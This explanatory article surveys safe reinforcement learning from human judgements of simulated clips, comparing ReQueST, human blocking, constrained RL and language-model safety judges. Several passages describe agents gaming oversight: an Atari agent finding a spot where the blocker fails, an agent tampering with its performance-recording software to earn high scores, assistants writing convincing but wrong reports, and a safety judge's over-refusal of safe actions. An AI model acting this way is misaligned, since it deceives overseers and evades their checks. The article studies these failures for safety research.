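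Driving in the simulator gave the strongest evidence about a reward model, but a person can't do it for dozens of models, so the team picked the settings whose agents did best in the "real" arena. The DROPJ researchers similarly compared safety weights by test-driving the resulting cars in the game, and some weights put the car on the grass more often than others. With a real car, finding the poor weights this way could cause the harm the method is supposed to prevent.

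Testing takes a long time even where some accidents are tolerable. To be 95% confident that a robot falls in fewer than 1% of episodes, a team needs about 300 episodes without a fall for each setting it wants to approve.

Rahtz and colleagues think a small, carefully made test set would have been the most principled solution. They briefly tried driving straight towards apples in the simulator and sketching the rewards themselves, but gave up because they would have had to repeat the work for six arenas. Clips like these test whether the reward model recognizes apples. A safety test would also need approaches to the edge at many angles and speeds. Because it would still use the simulator's images, it could not reveal a danger that the simulator does not draw.

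## When the method fits and when another is better

Judging simulated clips suits a project that can record enough safe behaviour, faces dangers that give some warning, and has people who can recognize those dangers on a screen. If any of these conditions isn't met, another method may work better, such as having a person watch the agent or writing a safety rule.

### Enough safe recordings

The 3D arena of Rahtz and colleagues meets this condition because almost anyone can steer the robot with a keyboard. Twenty people could share the 160 hours of recording, and anyone who strayed too close to the edge could turn back. The researchers say they can't tell how much recording a real task such as loading a dishwasher would need.

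Helicopter aerobatics is a poor fit for the method because the recordings have to include the manoeuvres, which few pilots can fly. Two pilots would need to record 80 hours each to match the arena's total. Once experts have flown the manoeuvres, the project may not need a reward model. Rahtz and colleagues cite work from 2010 in which Pieter Abbeel and colleagues learned a helicopter's dynamics and then rewarded the controller for following a set trajectory. Pretraining might reduce the number of recordings a hard task needs, but nobody has tried this for aerobatics with ReQueST.

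The simulator also has to predict the behavior of whatever the agent will interact with. *Trial without Error*, the 2017 study of human blocking, points out that simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people. The method therefore suits a robot alone in a warehouse aisle better than one in a crowded corridor.

### Danger that people can see coming

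The method fits hazards that develop gradually, such as a robot approaching a platform's edge, because a labeller can mark down each of the many frames before the fall. It fits less well when no earlier frames show the danger, as when a robot drops a porcelain cup onto a stone floor.

According to Rahtz and colleagues, people can meet this condition even if they can only recognize a larger set of states that surrounds the unsafe ones. For example, a labeller could give a bad score to every clip in which the robot holds the cup high above stone, and the robot would learn to carry it low or over a carpet. But the reward model would then penalize a lot of harmless behaviour. If the robot's job is to put cups on a high shelf in a stone-floored kitchen, it can't do that without getting bad scores.

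Another solution is for the reward model to score the action. Reddy and colleagues' reward model can take the action as an input, so it could learn that opening the gripper above stone is bad even though the picture a moment earlier looks fine. The 2022 reward model could not learn this because it scores single pictures. Neither model would help much if the cup slips out of a closed gripper, since the robot takes no action that a person could have labeled.

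### Danger that people can recognize

People can recognize a car crash in a clip, but Reddy and colleagues give sequential drug treatments and managing a public transit system as tasks where people may be unable to judge the agent's behaviour.

A clip of a simulated drug regimen may end too soon to show harm. If a drug damages the liver over six months, the first week looks harmless. A chart of liver function over the full six months would show the damage, if the simulator stayed accurate for that long. But a doctor who sees the whole course may still not know whether the treatment was good, because a patient who gets worse under one regimen might have got worse even faster under every other.

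Tampering is harder to judge because the evidence may not appear in the clip. In the arena with the red blocks, contractors could see the robot approaching a block. If an agent instead altered the software that records its performance, the camera might show only a robot doing its job well. People would give the clip high scores, and the reward model would learn to give tampering high rewards.

### AI assistance for the person judging

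Reddy and colleagues suggest running ReQueST inside a framework that helps people evaluate complex behaviour. One candidate is *recursive reward modeling*, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018. It starts by training AI assistants on narrower tasks that people can judge unaided. People then use the assistants to judge a harder task, and the agent trained on those judgements can help them judge an even harder one.

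For the drug regime, one assistant might find records of patients who had similar treatment, and another might list known interactions between the drugs. A doctor can check both kinds of answer, so ordinary human feedback is enough to train these assistants. The doctor would then use the assistants' reports to judge the simulated regime. With a learned simulator, an assistant could also, for example, extend the clip by six months or replay it with a different dose to see whether the patient does better.

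The assistants would have their own faults. One trained on people's approval may learn to write reports that sound convincing but are wrong. One that uses the same simulator that produced the clip will share the simulator's errors. If the recordings contain no trace of the liver damage, neither the clip nor the extended version will show it.

Reddy and colleagues did not test the combination. Rahtz and colleagues also say that such techniques need further progress before they can guard against tampering that humans can't recognize, and later methods such as DROPJ and Sim-OPRL don't use them. For now, a project should assume that its labellers will have to recognize the danger themselves.

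### What the alternatives require

| Method | What it needs at the start | Where harm can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Judging simulated clips | Recordings that cover the environment, and people who recognize danger in a clip | While people record, and at deployment |
| A person who blocks actions | A reward function, a slow enough environment and constant attention | When the person or the classifier misses a dangerous action |
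| Constrained reinforcement learning | A reward function and a programmed safety rule | During training, since most versions only limit violations, and wherever the rule has gaps |
| Imitation | Demonstrations of the task done well | At deployment, in situations that the demonstrations don't cover |
| Offline learning | Recordings with rewards or human labels | While people record, and at deployment |

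If accidents in training do no harm, ordinary feedback on real clips may be the simplest choice. ReQueST had no advantage on two of its three original tests when the agent faced the same conditions as in training, so ordinary feedback would have worked as well there.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error*, a person replaces each catastrophic action with a safe one before it takes effect, and the agent receives a penalty. A network called the *blocker* learns from these decisions and takes over from the person after about four and a half hours.

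In each of three Atari games, the researchers chose one outcome to count as a catastrophe. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, supervision cut the death rate by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but that is still about 100 deaths in a million frames.

Part of the difficulty was that dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level and collect more points. With an early version of the blocker, the agent found a way to do this after 16 million frames. It waited for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a situation that presumably looked unlike the blocker's training examples. ReQueST looks for comparable faults in a reward model before the agent can exploit them, by searching for trajectories with high predicted reward.

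Penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them did not work. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept changing, ranging from one in a billion to three in ten. The researchers attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. ReQueST's planner avoids this problem because its networks don't change after deployment.

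The main obstacle is labour. The researchers calculate the time $C$ that a person has to spend watching as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where $t$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of attempted catastrophes the blocker needs as examples. For Pong, the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. With an agent that careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of watching around the clock. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from, and the researchers estimate that watching it would take at least a year.

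Simulated clips reduce $\rho$ because people or software can steer towards danger on purpose. In DROPJ's test with two annotators, 54% of the queries showed something unsafe. At 7.9 seconds per query, each dangerous example took about 15 seconds of labelling. In Pong, each took a little over two minutes at first and would have taken about 22 hours with the careful agent. The comparison is rough, since the games differ and DROPJ's figure leaves out the time spent on recordings for the simulator.

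Blocking also works only if the environment is slow enough for people to react and a last-moment correction can prevent the catastrophe. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, the DROPJ paper, adds that constant supervision is impractical for systems that must run continuously. When a person can keep up, though, blocking handles some cases that simulated clips don't. The person can stop the command to open the gripper above the stone floor, and nobody has to build a simulator that predicts how bystanders will move.

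The two methods could be combined by training a blocker on judgements of simulated clips and using it to guard the real agent. Blockers transferred well between agents in Pong, where a blocker trained on one agent stopped every catastrophe by several others, including an agent previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. *Trial without Error* suggests a similar use of simulation, in which an agent learns to seek out catastrophes.

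### Written rules, imitation and recorded data

Constrained reinforcement learning maximizes reward while limiting how often or how badly the agent breaks a rule. This works well when a sensor measures the danger directly, as with speed, force or the distance to the nearest person. Someone can write such a rule in minutes, so labelling hundreds of clips to teach it would be a waste. It is much harder to write a rule for whether a stack of plates looks likely to topple, though people can judge this at a glance.

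Most of these methods try to minimize violations during training rather than prevent them all. Rahtz and colleagues cite an exception by Yuping Luo and Tengyu Ma (2021), whose method starts from a trivial but safe policy and gradually allows more behaviour. It guarantees that the policy will avoid unsafe states, but the user has to specify those states in advance. A written rule can also supplement a learned reward. For example, ReQueST's planner could discard every plan that exceeds a speed limit and use the reward model to choose among the rest.

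Imitation trains an agent to copy demonstrations. It needs less data than ReQueST because the agent doesn't have to learn how the whole environment works. It is probably the best choice when people already do the task well and small mistakes are easy to correct. Rahtz and colleagues object that the agent's performance depends on the quality of the demonstrations. For safety, the more serious problem is that small errors can take the agent somewhere the demonstrators never went. If the demonstrators all kept to the middle of the platform, the agent has no example of how to turn back from the edge.

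Offline learning trains a policy on existing recordings. Rahtz and colleagues expect it to use human labels less efficiently than ReQueST, since people can label only what the recordings contain. They also object that, without a simulator, nobody can check the policy's safety before running it in the real environment. This objection partly applies to their own method, because their simulators were not good enough to test an agent for a whole episode. Offline learning is more attractive when large records already include failures, as hospital records do. Sim-OPRL combines the two approaches by learning from recorded data but asking for human feedback on simulated trajectories.

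### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can do harm by deleting files, leaking private data or sending money. Several recent projects use simulated runs to teach a model which of these actions are unsafe.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used language models to plan tasks containing one unsafe action and to simulate the tools' responses. The software then went back to just before the unsafe action and generated two safe continuations, one in which the agent refused and one in which it noticed the risk and finished the task another way. A separate run used the same tools for a harmless purpose, so that the judge wouldn't learn to treat the tools themselves as a sign of danger. The researchers trained this judge, a fairly small model with 4 billion parameters, on 3,000 examples and improved it with reinforcement learning. It checks each tool call before the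 agent carries it out.

On two benchmarks of attacks against agents, the judge reduced the average share of successful attacks by 77%, to about 5%, while performance on harmless tasks fell by only 2.8 points. The trade-off was worse on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful behaviour by agents. The score for malicious actions fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

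Some of this carries over to reward models trained on simulated clips:

- **Unfamiliar dangers.** A judge trained on two of eight kinds of risk was right in 74.9% of cases involving the other six. Training on all eight raised this only to 76.8%, while the original language model scored 49.6%.
- **Excessive caution.** After the first stage of training, the judge recognized 91.1% of unsafe cases but only 69.3% of safe ones. Giving more weight to whichever group it judged less accurately changed these figures to 86.4% and 78.4%. A reward model trained on many simulated accidents may need the same correction.

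The study provides no evidence about human judgement, because language models both wrote and labelled the runs. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the data may contain the labelling model's biases and errors. The judge also only filters actions, whereas ReQueST's reward model defines what the agent should aim for. *RUBAS* (2026) is closer to ReQueST in that it trains the agent itself, in constructed tool environments, using rewards based on written rubrics. Only 118 of its 2,353 training cases are benign, so excessive caution could be a problem there too.

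StepGuard doesn't predict an action's consequences, but *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to describe the likely consequences in words before a computer-using agent acts. In one example, an agent changes a computer's main Python version to get a project running, which looks harmless but breaks other software that depends on the old version. Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks. They also trained a smaller model to make the predictions, but its training examples came from one of the benchmarks they used to test it.

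Later tests were less encouraging. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared four agents with and without such predictions. Requiring every eligible action to pass a check raised all four agents' safety scores on digital office work by 3 to 10 points. On simulated household tasks, the share completed with confirmed safety rose for one agent and fell for the other three. The checks also made the models process about six times as much text on the office tasks and three times as much on the household tasks.

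Zhao and colleagues found that predictions became much less reliable further into the future. When they replaced the content of one agent's predictions with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points, but it completed less of its work. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from the interruption itself. ReQueST's planner always picks the plan with the highest predicted score, so it can't disregard a prediction, and unreliable long-range predictions could do it more harm.

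### Physical robots

No published study appears to have used a physical robot to test a reward model trained on people's judgements of simulated clips. Rahtz and colleagues left this to future work, and DROPJ's experiments with real users were in racing games.

Other learned reward models have failed in ways that this method's might too. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use large pretrained models to judge robots. It cites a real-robot experiment in which learned reward models gave too much reward to unsafe behaviour that people rejected. The paper also reports tests of 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best evaluators ranked whole attempts well enough to select the good ones, but their moment-by-moment scores were less useful because they followed how far the attempt had progressed more closely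 than the actual state of the task. No evaluator signalled when the camera had missed the decisive view.

A ReQueST planner adds up moment-by-moment scores, so it would rely on the kind of scoring these evaluators do worst. These results don't measure how well a model trained on simulated accidents would perform, but they are a reason to test a general-purpose evaluator on the hazards in question before using it instead of such a model.

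According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), systems that let people take over from robots learning in the real world generally rely on the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and make the correction. The paper's own method gives these jobs to a second learning agent, but a person can still take control. A first trial of ReQueST on real hardware would also need a person who can take control, since nobody has measured how often its planner makes dangerous mistakes there.
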